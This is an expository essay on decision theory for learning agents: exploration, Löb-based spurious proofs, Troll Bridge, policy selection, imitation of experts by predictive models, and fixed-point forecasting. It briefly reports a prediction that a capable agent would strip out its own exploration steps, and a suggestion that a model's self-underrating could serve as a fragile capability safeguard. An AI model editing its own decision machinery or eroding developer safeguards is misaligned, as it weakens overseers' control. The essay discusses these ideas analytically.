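A logical inductor may not need exploration to choose the ten-dollar bill. A commenter on Garrabrant's post says it would be enough to make the inductor logically consistent and certain of whatever it has already proved. But the bills stand in for harder problems, in which the agent can't prove what its actions would lead to and has to learn from experience.

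### Why doubt about oneself may not be enough

No real program can be completely certain what it will do, since its hardware might fail. This doubt keeps the formula defined but doesn't make its result sensible. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that always takes the left path. It would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and then it would probably do other harmful things too. So going right looks terrible to the agent, and if that is its only reason for going left, it has reasoned badly.

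The same thing can happen with the bills. Suppose the agent gives itself a one-in-a-million chance of taking the ten, but only through a fault that would also make it drop the money. The expected utility of taking the ten is then defined and equal to 0, so the agent takes the five. The estimate is correct for the cases where the fault occurs. Uncertainty about the world doesn't remove the problem either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the two bills can still find the usual spurious proof for the case where it does.

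A commenter proposed giving each bill an infinitely small probability, only to avoid dividing by zero. Garrabrant replied that this is a tiny amount of exploration if the agent acts on the probability, and unjustified if the probability only represents uncertainty. He then added to the problem a twin with the same code and a checker that pays both agents nothing if they choose differently. An agent that ignores every proof about its own choice can still prove, by Löb's theorem, that its twin takes the five, and then the ten looks worthless again. The commenter answered that the twin has the same tiny chance of taking either bill, so neither agent can be certain what the other will do.

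### Exploring into disaster

Taking the five as an experiment costs $5, but some experiments can't be undone. *Musings on Exploration* mentions launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downwards near the ground, and overwriting one's own code with random bits. An agent that presses a fatal button with probability 0.001 per round has a 63% chance of pressing it within 1,000 rounds and a 99% chance within 5,000.

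*Density Zero Exploration* (2017) describes agents that explore less and less often. With the two bills, an agent that explores with probability 1/k in round k, starting from the second round, takes the five about 13 times in a million rounds and loses about $67. If it explored with a constant probability of 0.01, it would lose $50,000. However, the 1/k schedule may explore too little in particular kinds of rounds. If the agent meets a special pair of bills only in rounds 4, 9, 16 and so on, it will explore on them only 0.64 times on average, however many rounds it plays. The post's solution is to count rounds separately within each set of rounds that the agent can efficiently recognise. *A difficulty with density zero exploration* (2018) found that slow feedback can also defeat this kind of exploration, though a later note on the post calls the problem not very relevant.

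If the agent explores less often, it loses less money on the bills but still isn't protected from the button. An agent on the 1/k schedule has a 1/n chance of getting through n rounds without pressing it. In general, an agent that keeps exploring for ever will eventually do something fatal if it can.

One alternative is to explore only when the expected benefit of the information exceeds the risk, as the diner with the Bayes-optimal plan did. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) recommends this over forced exploration, under which an agent would eventually press any button that destroys the world. But an agent that is certain the ten is worthless sees no benefit in trying it, so it can keep making the original mistake. *Musings on Exploration* suggests asking a human when an action might be a trap, and argues that most false fears can be checked more safely, for instance with small-scale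 tests. A commenter was less confident, because the only way to learn whether some physical process destroys the universe might be an experiment that could destroy it.

The agent could also learn from copies that explore in its place. One commenter on the post suggests that a very large mind could simulate a somewhat smaller one facing the bills, and learn from the simulation even if it will meet the bills only once. Garrabrant similarly suggests learning from simulated worlds in which the agent's random draws came out differently. This works only if the rest of the world doesn't also respond to what the agent does in those worlds.

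*Musings on Exploration* also predicts that a capable agent would remove its own exploration steps, much as a sampler would prefer to be replaced by a maximiser. A commenter replies that an agent that understands the purpose of these steps would keep them.

### When others respond to the explored act

Even a harmless experiment can mislead, because an act may have different effects when nobody expects it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant to be a security guard, whose interviewer can read the applicant's code. Stealing as a rare random experiment may benefit the applicant, since the interviewer can't predict it or may forgive it as a one-off. But an applicant who learned from this to steal regularly would never get the job.

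Garrabrant's version uses the bills and a predictor that knows exactly as much as the agent. If the predictor adds $100 times the probability it gives to the agent taking the five, the bonus in any round is the same whichever bill the agent takes, because the predictor can't foresee when the agent will explore. The ten therefore always pays $5 more. With ε = 0.01, the agent settles on taking the ten 99% of the time and averages $10.95, though it would average $104.05 if it took the five 99% of the time. This matches the result of Bell and colleagues that learners of this kind can settle only on ratifiable policies.

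The agent could instead explore in a way that others can foresee, and so learn what happens when it takes the five reliably. *Predictable Exploration* (2017) raises two problems with this. If the agent can also foresee its own experiments, it is again certain of its choice and has no sensible estimate of what would happen if it took the other bill. Opponents may also exploit its predictability. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. A player who predictably cooperates as an experiment invites betrayal, and so learns not to cooperate.

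The post suggests avoiding exploitation by experimenting with policies instead of single acts. One such policy, NicerBot, cooperates with a probability slightly higher than the one it estimates for the other player. If two NicerBots start at 50% and each adds one percentage point to the other's latest figure, they reach full cooperation after 50 rounds. An opponent who foresees the policy has a reason to cooperate, so the experiment turns out well and the agent may adopt the policy. But a cleverer opponent can teach the agent to be exploited by refusing to cooperate until the agent tries a more generous policy.

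### The troll under the bridge

*Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Sam Eisenstat, presents a problem for the chicken rule. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or stay put, which is worth 0. A troll blows up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, only if the agent crosses for a "dumb reason". Suppose the agent crosses if it assigns crossing probability 0, which is a version of the chicken rule, and otherwise crosses only if crossing has the higher expected utility. The troll counts only crossing under the chicken rule as crossing for a dumb reason.

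Suppose there is a proof that crossing gives −10. The agent is certain of whatever it has proved, so staying looks better. If it crosses anyway, it must be because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. So if there is a proof that crossing gives −10, then crossing does give −10. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and the agent stays.

The agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion lost it only a millionth of a unit, because it is certain that the explosion would happen. A similar argument applies to an agent that explores at random, if the troll also counts exploring as a dumb reason to cross. An agent based on a logical inductor may cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, then find the proof and never cross again except to explore.

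*Musings on Exploration* calls the test unfair because the troll punishes the experiments an agent needs to learn. One could design a similar troll for most learning methods. But an ordinary learner that starts out optimistic crosses without exploring, gets 10 and keeps crossing. Only a pessimistic learner, which crosses only to explore and meets an explosion each time, continues to avoid the bridge. The agent in *Troll Bridge* ends up refusing to cross regardless of its initial beliefs, even though it could cross safely. This makes the example a stronger objection to that agent's reasoning than to exploration in general.

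One commenter on *Troll Bridge* finds the refusal reasonable, since crossing would show that the agent's logic had broken down. The reply compares this to a chess player who rejects a move because "I'd have to be mad to play it" before looking at what the move does.

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* proposes that the agent keep its estimates of what an act would cause separate from what it can deduce by assuming the act. The two should agree in real situations, because otherwise someone could offer the agent a set of bets that it is sure to lose. But they may differ within a hypothetical argument. A hypothetical proof that crossing is bad then wouldn't stop the agent from crossing, and the argument that leads to Löb's theorem would fail. The post doesn't construct an agent that works this way.

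### Choosing a policy early

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) develops the idea of experimenting with policies. The agent runs its logical inductor for a short time and uses its early beliefs to choose a policy, which is a rule for turning later beliefs into an action. It then runs the inductor for longer and follows the policy. The agent can't foresee its own experiments at the early stage, but an observer with more computing time can, so the agent learns what happens when others expect it to follow a policy.

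With the ordinary bills, the agent learns to take the ten, because it keeps trying different policies and so can't go on believing that the ten is bad. The method also works in a version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor has less computing time than the agent but enough to work out which policy the agent will choose. If the predictor fills the box when it is at least 95% sure that the agent will one-box, the agent one-boxes slightly more than 95% of the time. If the predictor fills the box in proportion to its confidence, the agent always one-boxes.

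The difficulty is deciding how early the agent should choose. If it chooses too early, its beliefs are still foolish, and if it chooses too late, it already knows the prediction and ignores its own influence on it. The post offers no principle for choosing the time and calls the method "a dirty trick". The method also seems to fail on the troll's bridge, since the early stage eventually has enough time to find the proof.

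### An auction of promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, uses no estimates for actions that the agent doesn't take. In the paper's terms, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent estimates its own reward each round, and in the long run its average estimate must not exceed its average reward. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further short of the total promised.

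Let the five be worth 0.5 and the ten 1. The hypothesis "take the ten and get 1" never overestimates the reward, so the agent may reject it only a finite number of times. After that, the agent's estimate must always be 1. To match this estimate, it has to earn 1 on average, so the share of rounds in which it takes the ten approaches 100%. The claim that the ten pays nothing can't prevent this, because a hypothesis predicts the reward only for the action it recommends.

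The paper constructs such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids what it promises, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid, chooses the action and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. One formula the paper suggests is 1/(n × i²) in round n for hypothesis number i. If "take the five" is number 1 and "take the ten" is number 2, the auction goes as follows:

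| Round | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Bill taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Five (a tie) |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | Five |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | Five |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.46 | Five |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.52 | Ten |
| 6 and later | 0.50 | 1.00 | Ten |

Once "take the ten" has won, it has enough money to bid 1 in every later round. A hypothesis that overestimates its reward loses money whenever it wins, and can then pay for further tests only from its allowance. The agent therefore experiments without random draws. Because the total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, the agent loses less and less on average to bad experiments.

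However, learning can be extremely slow. If "take the ten" were number 10 on the list, and no earlier hypothesis recommended the ten, its allowance would take about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to reach the 0.5 it needs. The theory guarantees good behaviour only in the limit. It also treats each round separately and requires the agent to go on testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting a higher reward than the agent's estimate, so it does not protect the agent from the fatal button.

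The approach also works when correctly predicting its own choice would give an agent a reason to change it. In the paper's "simplified adversarial offer", one option always pays 1/2. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option, and 0 otherwise. A maximiser that knows what it will choose always has a reason to choose the other option, so no maximiser can have that knowledge. The agent in the paper learns to take the sure 1/2 almost always, because the other option pays nothing whenever the agent tries it. Learners that aim to minimise regret would have to randomise here, using draws the environment can't predict. The paper doesn't make this a requirement of rationality, since some agents may have no such draws.

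The agent must also have slightly more computing power than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never take the recommended action, so it would never test the promise.

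## The three cards game: sampling from a forecast of success

The agents with the two bills went wrong because they were too sure of their own choice. A self-model that gives every option some chance can also mislead an agent, if the model describes how somebody less skilful behaves. This can easily happen to an agent built from a predictive model, a program that has learned from many records to predict what comes next in them, as a language model does with text. A program that can predict a grandmaster's chess moves can also play chess by making the moves it predicts.

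*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a three-card game. In each of three rounds, the player puts down either a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win. A sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses.

### What winners do

Suppose the model has learned from players who chose every card at random. Out of 800 such players, 400 start with a diamond, and 100 of these go on to play two more diamonds and win. The other 400 start with a heart, and 200 of them win. Of the 300 winners, 100 started with a diamond. An agent that samples its first card from the model's predictions for winners therefore starts with a diamond with probability 1/3.

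This is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(a | win) = P(a) × P(win | a) / Σ P(b) × P(win | b), summed over all actions b.

If a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, then P(win | a) is the expected utility of action a. When the self-model gives all actions the same probability, as it does here, P(a) cancels, leaving the proportional rule. Otherwise, the actions that the recorded players took more often get extra weight. The rule also gets the natural zero it otherwise lacks, because losing is worth 0.

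A maximiser with the same self-model values a first diamond at 1/4 and a first heart at 1/2, so it always plays the heart and wins half its games. The sampler wins 67% of its games, although its win rate would be only 1/3 × 1/4 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 42% if the self-model's figures were right. Once it has played a diamond, it always plays two more, because every winner in the records who started with a diamond did so. The maximiser would do the same, so a first diamond is worth 1 to either agent, and the self-model's figure of 1/4 is correct only for the random players. The averaging argument compares actions by the agent's own estimates, so it doesn't guarantee that the maximiser will do at least as well as the sampler when those estimates are wrong.

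Douglas and colleagues call this mismatch predictor-policy incoherence. It makes an agent too cautious, so the agent avoids plans that need several good moves in a row. A larger model or more records of the same kind wouldn't help, since the model already predicts the recorded players perfectly. Professor Procrastinate also rates a plan lower because of what he may do later, but his forecast may well be accurate.

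If the maximiser learns only from its own play, it never corrects the forecast. All its games start with a heart, so it sees no evidence about diamonds. It could instead work backwards from the last card and calculate what it would do at each point. That is easy with three cards but infeasible in a game as long as chess.

### Retraining on one's own wins

The sampler plays a diamond in a third of its games, so it can learn from those games. Suppose it plays many games, keeps the ones it wins, retrains the model on them, and plays again by copying the new model.

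| Rounds of learning from wins | Odds of diamond to heart on the first card | Chance of a diamond first | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random players) | 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1:2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2:1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 4:1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 8:1 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 256:1 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

Each round multiplies the odds of a first diamond against a first heart by the ratio of their chances of winning. In the first round the ratio is (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2, so the agent plays a diamond first less often than the random players did. From the second round on, the agent plays perfectly after its first card, so a first diamond always wins and a first heart wins half the time. The ratio is then 2, and the odds double each round.

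Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated conditioning on success converges to an optimal policy if the first policy has full support, meaning that it gives every action some probability in every situation. The theorem covers any problem with finitely many situations, actions and steps in which the agent either succeeds or fails at the end. For a single step, the probability of action a after k rounds is proportional to P₀(a) × P(win | a)^k, where P₀(a) is its original probability. The probability of every inferior action therefore shrinks towards zero, while actions that tie for best keep their original proportions. For longer problems, the proof works backwards from the last step. That step doesn't depend on how the agent got there, so its probabilities settle regardless of what happens earlier. Once the later steps have settled, the same argument applies to the step before them.

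Payoffs can also be amounts instead of wins and losses. Reward-weighted regression multiplies each action's probability by its expected payoff, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that this never makes a policy worse and that it converges to the best one, provided that all payoffs are positive and the learner can represent any policy. With expected utilities of 6, 3 and 1, one round turns uniform choice into the proportional rule, which averages 4.6, and a second round raises the average to 5.30. For a single choice like this one, the gain in each round is the variance of the utilities under the current policy divided by their average, so learning stops only when all the actions the agent might still choose have the same expected utility.

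The zero of the utility scale no longer affects where the agent ends up, but it still affects how fast it gets there. After ten rounds, the agent takes the best action 99.9% of the time, but only 87% of the time if we add 10 to every utility.

### Where retraining gets stuck

The full-support condition is needed because a probability of zero stays at zero whatever it is multiplied by. A player who is certain to start with a heart therefore stays certain, and the forecast is a bad fixed point.

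A very small probability satisfies the theorem but may be too small in practice. Suppose the recorded players chose a diamond only 1% of the time at each step. After the first round, the odds against a first diamond are about 495,000 to 1. Nineteen more doublings would make the diamond the more likely card. But only one game in a million is a win with three diamonds, so 10,000 recorded games would contain none 99% of the time. A model that simply counted wins would then give the diamond a probability of zero, and later rounds could never raise it. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) makes the same point about language models: many correct answers are so improbable at the start that training on a limited number of samples will miss them.

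The agent must also be able to tell its situations apart. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (Barzilai, Wolf and Basri, 2026) analyses a problem much like the three cards game, as a simplified model of training language models by checking only their final answers. The learner chooses twice between options 1 and 2. Choosing 1 both times always wins, choosing 2 both times wins half the time, and choosing one of each loses. The learner can't base its second choice on its first.

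Let p be the probability of choosing 1 at each step. The chance of winning is p after a 1 and (1 − p)/2 after a 2, so choosing 1 helps only if p is above 1/3. A learner that starts above 1/3 ends up always winning, and one that starts below it ends up always choosing 2 and winning half the time. At p = 0.3, for instance, the chances are 0.30 and 0.35, so training on wins lowers p, which makes option 1 look worse still. Full support doesn't help here as it does in the cards game, where the agent can see that it has played a diamond and learn what to do next, which raises the value of the first diamond.

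### Choosing as a form of inference

Researchers call this approach control as inference. The agent treats its own future success as an observed fact and infers what it must have done. When outcomes vary by degree, researchers define an artificial "success" event whose probability is proportional to exp(β × utility). If each action leads to a known outcome, conditioning on this event gives the softmax rule, again weighted by how common each action was in the records.

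If outcomes depend on chance, conditioning on success can give quite different results from the softmax rule. In the earlier choice between a sure 2 and a 10% chance of 10, the gamble is worth only 1 on average, and the softmax rule with β = 1 takes it 27% of the time. Conditioning on success instead gives the sure 2 a weight of exp(2) = 7.4 and the gamble a weight of 0.1 × exp(10) + 0.9 × exp(0), or about 2,204, so it takes the gamble 99.7% of the time. Most people with very high payoffs gambled and were lucky, and an agent that copies them mistakes their luck for skill. The problem doesn't arise in the cards game, where the utility is the chance of winning.

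Luck also causes trouble for upside-down reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a goal as a command. After each attempt, the agent stores what it did as an example of how to reach the goal it actually reached. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) proves that repeating this process leads to optimal behaviour when the effects of actions are certain, and to nearly optimal behaviour when they are nearly certain. In noisier environments, a tiny change in the odds can make the agent's performance change abruptly.

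Noise can stop the learner from improving. In a small example, a left button turns on a red light 90% of the time and a green light otherwise, and a right button does the reverse. The learner starts by pressing buttons at random and gets each command equally often. Of the attempts that produced red, 90% used the left button, so the learner presses left 90% of the time on the command "red" and gets red 82% of the time. It never improves on this because it still presses the two buttons equally often overall, so the next batch of examples looks the same. If it kept only the attempts that produced the light it was told to produce, the odds for the correct button would rise from 9:1 to 81:1 in the next round.

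### Treating one's own acts as evidence

Douglas and colleagues' theorem assumes the agent can see everything that matters to its choice. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes what goes wrong when the recorded experts knew something the records leave out.

Douglas and colleagues give the example of an expert trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall, and who always profits by buying or selling accordingly. Records of the expert's trading show the trades and the profits, but not what the expert knew. A model trained on these records correctly predicts that the expert will profit after either buying or selling. An agent that imitates the expert doesn't know which way the share will move, so it buys half the time, sells half the time, and profits half the time. But once it has bought, it predicts with certainty that it will profit, because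 in the records the expert bought only when the share was about to rise.

The trader's imitator has an auto-suggestive delusion, meaning that it treats its own past actions as evidence of knowledge it doesn't have. The card player instead misjudges what it will do later. A language model can make the imitator's mistake in conversation. If asked who wrote a paper, it may guess "Maxwell" and then treat its own guess as evidence that Maxwell is the author.

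Ortega and colleagues remedy this by treating the agent's own acts as interventions. The agent may learn from what an act leads to, but not from the fact that it performed the act. They tested this on five slot machines, of which the best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

Suppose an imitator treats its own plays as if the expert had made them. Playing machine 3 multiplies the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than machine 4, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the machine then pays nothing, the odds fall by a factor of 0.75/0.25 = 3, so they have doubled overall even though the imitator lost. In two of three runs of twenty rounds, such an imitator spent most of its plays on a wrong machine. When the agent treated its plays as interventions, a loss divided the odds by three and a win tripled them.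 In all three runs, this agent mostly played the best machine in the last ten rounds. Ortega and colleagues point out that this method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis and does what the expert would do if it were true.

Evidential decision theory doesn't require the delusion. An expert buying a share is good news about the share, but someone who knows they are guessing learns nothing about it from their own purchase. The model's error is to apply probabilities to itself that are correct only for the expert.

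The remedy requires knowing which hidden facts influenced the expert, and in general this can't be learned from recordings alone. One solution is for an expert to say, at each step of training, what they would have done. Douglas and colleagues show that retraining the model on its own acts also works and doesn't need an expert. Half of the imitator's purchases lose money, so after a purchase the retrained model predicts a profit only half the time. But the outcomes must come from the world. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own text goes back into its training data unchecked, retraining only confirms its delusions.

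### Tests on small and large models

Douglas and colleagues tested both ideas in 2024 on very small models. They tested the delusion with a padlock that has 15 switches. The correct settings for ten of the switches never change, and the settings for the other five are different in every game. The model learned from experts who knew the whole code, so after flipping the last switches it wrongly expected the lock to open. The researchers measured the gap between its forecast and the true chance. The gap was 1.386 at first, equivalent to being certain of success when the true chance is 25%. After the model had trained on its own attempts, the gap fell to 0.177, equivalent to being certain when the true chance is 84%. Its accuracy at finding the code rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so it had mainly learned to expect failure.

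To study incoherence, they trained a model with 2.7 million parameters on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe and had it play the moves it predicted for winners. Against an opponent that moved at random, with a draw counting as half a win, it scored 0.71 when it went first. Retraining on 10,000 of its own games raised the score to 0.82, and a second retraining raised it to 0.83. The measured incoherence didn't fall steadily, but the theory predicts only that it vanishes in the limit.

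Later work on larger models gives the theory partial support. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, tested a four-billion-parameter language model on arithmetic puzzles, each with a single whole-number answer. The untrained model solved 67.3% of the test puzzles. One round of training on its own correct answers left it at 66.9%, and three rounds brought it to 70.1%. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that draws fresh answers at each of 300 steps and also learns from wrong ones, reached 77.8%. The gain from repeating the rounds is small, since running the same model on another machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

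Two other results from the study fit the theory better. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 sampled puzzles, the untrained model solved 98% of them, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. Training made occasional successes reliable without adding new ones, as one would expect if it multiplies existing probabilities. The theorem compares actions within each situation, but in the simpler method Chaudhry pooled the correct answers to all puzzles, so easy puzzles dominated the training data. In the mixed-difficulty set, a third of the puzzles were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers.

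Larger models also show something like the slot-machine delusion. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) found that models from Google's Gemma2 family tend to repeat whichever actions they have taken most often. Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning reduced this repetition but did not eliminate it. The cause may be different, because training on text may also lead a model to repeat itself.

When people ask large models to forecast their own success, the models tend to be too optimistic. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chances of success before they started tasks on a computer terminal, and reports that every model was overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Claude models became more overconfident as they worked through long programming tasks, while most OpenAI models became slightly better at telling which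 attempts would succeed. The card player, by contrast, underrates its later play. These results show no sign of excessive caution, but they don't refute the theory, because the percentage a model states may not match the forecast implicit in its choices.

Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might sometimes want to keep both failures to limit what a powerful model can do. A model that underrates its later moves would avoid long and complicated plans. But this safeguard would be fragile, because developers routinely train models on their own outputs, which tends to remove it.

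### Random steps near a cliff

A self-model can also be too optimistic. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) compare two learners that have to cross a grid beside a cliff. A learner loses 1 point for every step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest path runs along the edge. Both learners explore by moving in a random direction on 10% of their steps.

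After each step, a learner revises its estimate for the action it has just taken, using the reward it received plus an estimate of what will follow. For the second part, Q-learning uses the highest estimate among the actions available on the next square, as if the learner will always choose the action it rates best. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) uses the estimate for the action the learner actually takes next, even if that action is random, so its forecast takes account of the learner's own random choices.

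Q-learning learns to walk along the edge of the cliff and sometimes falls off. SARSA learns a longer path further from the cliff and scores better during training. A learner on the edge must cross ten squares, with a 2.5% chance on each of randomly stepping off, so it has a 22% chance of falling before it gets across. It loses at least 22 points on average this way, while a detour along the top of the grid takes only four extra steps. If both learners gradually stop exploring, both end up on the edge, which is then the best path. Q-learning forecasts the results of acting without exploration, so its forecast is wrong while it explores and becomes correct once it stops.

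In the cards game, both Q-learning and SARSA would learn to prefer the diamond. Q-learning would value it at 1. SARSA, playing a random card on 10% of its turns, would play each later diamond with probability 0.95, so it would value the first one at 0.95² ≈ 0.90, well above the heart's 0.5. The heart would be the better first card only if the agent played at random on more than about 59% of its turns, and SARSA would then correctly choose it.

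## A motor that runs on the agent's own forecast

The card player forecasts a move and then makes it. In *FixDT*, a 2023 post, Abram Demski considers a robot that skips the second step. Its motor responds directly to the robot's belief about whether the motor will run. The motor runs if the robot is sure it will, and stays off if the robot is sure it won't. The robot acts by choosing what to believe about itself. The post's title stands for "fixed-point decision theory", a name Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant.

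### The best forecast that comes true

Demski's agent starts with a response function b for each event instead of a single probability. The function gives the chance of the event for every forecast the agent might make. If the robot gives "the motor will run" probability p, it thinks the motor will then run with probability b(p). Tomorrow's weather doesn't depend on what the robot thinks, so the response function for the weather is constant.

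Demski requires the forecast to be a fixed point, meaning that b(p) = p, because otherwise believing it would make it wrong. The forecast must also have at least as high an expected utility as any other fixed point. If running is worth 2, staying off is worth 1, and the only fixed points are 0 and 1, the robot forecasts that the motor will run, and it does.

This agent needs no list of possible actions. It may be able to control anything that responds to its beliefs, such as a motor, the fingers that type a sentence or the troops whose general expects them to move.

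The first requirement would be useless without a fixed point. Demski guarantees one by requiring b to be continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the response jump. Since b(p) is a probability, b(p) − p can't be negative at p = 0 or positive at p = 1. Because b(p) − p is continuous, it must equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, and there b(p) = p. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this to forecasts about many events at once.

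The argument fails without continuity. Let X be the sentence "the agent's probability for X is below 1/2". X is true if that probability is below 1/2 and false otherwise. The response, which here is X's truth value, therefore jumps from 1 to 0 at 1/2 and never equals the forecast. Bob's response never matched the forecast either, because he defied every prediction he saw.

If the response instead falls in a straight line from 1 at p = 0.49 to 0 at p = 0.51, then b(0.5) = 0.5, and the agent can settle on 50%. Strictly speaking, X is then false, since 50% is not below 50%. But Demski treats continuity as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge, and an agent that knows its own probabilities only approximately can't tell which side of 1/2 its probability is on.

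### Three ways to wire the motor

The simplest motor runs with probability p, where p is the robot's own forecast, so every forecast is a fixed point. If the robot expects the motor to run 40% of the time, it will, and the same is true of 90%. Suppose the robot forecasts the frequency it has seen so far, counting one imaginary run and one imaginary pause so that it starts at 1/2. If the motor runs on the first trial, the forecast rises to 2/3, which makes another run more likely. The forecast eventually settles on a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

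A second kind of motor exaggerates the forecast, for instance by squaring the odds. A forecast of 0.6 has odds of 3:2, so the motor runs with odds of 9:4, or 69% of the time. If the robot then raises its forecast to 69%, the motor runs 84% of the time. The forecasts 0, 0.5 and 1 are all fixed points, but repeated revision moves any other forecast away from 0.5 and towards 0 or 1. When a forecast is close to 0.5, each revision roughly doubles its distance from 0.5.

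The third motor weights each possibility by its utility. With running worth 2 and staying off worth 1, it runs with probability

2p / (2p + 1 × (1 − p)) = 2p / (1 + p).

A robot whose forecast starts at 0.5 moves to 0.67, the value the proportional rule would give, and then to 0.8, 0.89 and on towards 1. The odds double at each step, as they did when the card player retrained on its own wins. A forecast of 0 is also a fixed point, but it is unstable, so a robot that gives the motor any chance of turning on ends up with the maximiser's choice.

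| Revision | Copies the belief | Squares the odds, from 0.4 | Squares the odds, from 0.6 | Weights by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.94 |

Utility has no effect on the motor that squares the odds. A robot that starts with a forecast of 0.4 and only corrects that forecast ends up with the motor off, although running is worth twice as much. It avoids this only if it knows the response function well enough to pick the better fixed point.

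### Why experience teaches only some fixed points

A robot that doesn't know how its motor works has to learn the response function. Demski suspects that it can do so only in part, because it sees whether the motor ran but never the probability that it would. The robot can give more weight to hypotheses that moved its forecast towards what then happened, but a hypothesis that agrees with the forecast doesn't move it.

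Suppose the motor runs with whatever probability p the robot forecasts. The robot gives 99% of its weight to this hypothesis and 1% to the hypothesis that the motor runs only half as often as forecast. It therefore expects the motor to run with probability 0.99p + 0.01 × p/2 = 0.995p, which equals p only when p is 0. So the robot has to forecast that the motor will stay off, and the motor stays off. Both hypotheses predicted this, so the false one keeps its weight forever. Demski compares this to the trader who kept an agent from ever taking the ten-dollar bill. Bounded inductive rationality might help, but he has no proposal for combining it with his theory.

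If the motor squares the odds, the same false hypothesis does little harm. The robot can still choose a forecast of about 99.5%, and the motor then runs even more often than that. The false hypothesis predicted about 50%, so its odds roughly halve each time the motor runs.

A repelling fixed point is much harder to learn. Suppose this motor overheats if it always runs, so the best result is to run it half the time. If the robot aims for a forecast of 50% but forecasts 52%, the motor runs 54% of the time. If it corrects its forecast to 54%, the motor runs 58% of the time, and after another correction, 65%. The robot could work out that there must be a fixed point between the forecasts that drift up and those that drift down, but it could stay there only by making no error at all.

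Demski's example is a news network that forecasts how many banks will suffer a run each week. Its reports frighten depositors, so there are about 5% more runs than it forecasts. A forecast of 100 leads to 105 runs, a corrected forecast of 105 leads to 110, and within 15 weeks the number has doubled. A forecast of no runs would come true, but corrections move any higher forecast further from zero. The network is honest and would prefer fewer runs, yet each correction leads to more of them.

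A reviewer of Demski's post sees nothing wrong with choosing only among attracting fixed points, and sketches how an agent could learn what it controls. There are two switches, A and B. One responds to the agent's forecast p that it will be up by being up with probability ½ + ½∛(2p − 1), which exaggerates the forecast. The other behaves like a fair coin. The agent considers each switch equally likely to be the one that responds, and can already settle on a forecast of 68% that A will be up. If A is the switch that responds, it will be up 85% of the time, which is good evidence that the agent controls it. As this evidence accumulates, the forecast can rise towards 100%.

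If the responsive switch used a cube instead of a cube root, it would weaken forecasts, and 50% would be the only fixed point at the start. The agent would then have nothing to choose between and would never discover that it has control. The reviewer's proposal therefore works for devices that exaggerate the agent's beliefs, but it doesn't help the news network, where the good outcome is a repelling fixed point.

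### Expecting to succeed

One remedy is to bias forecasts towards success, an idea Demski takes from active inference. In this theory, associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and reduces any mismatch either by revising the prediction or by acting to make it true. *Hierarchical Active Inference* explains that the theory has no separate measure of value. An outcome's value is the logarithm of the probability the agent gives it in advance, so the agent expects to get what it wants.

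The body may contain a motor of this kind. *Priors and proprioceptive predictions* (Parr, Ramstead and Friston, 2025) describes commands to the muscles as predictions of what the body will feel. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the signals that a raised arm would send. Reflex circuits in the spinal cord compare this prediction with the actual signals from the muscles, and contract the muscles until the two match. The more confident the prediction, the more strongly the reflex acts to remove a mismatch. The paper connects this with Ouija boards, where people who strongly expect the pointer to move may move it without meaning to.

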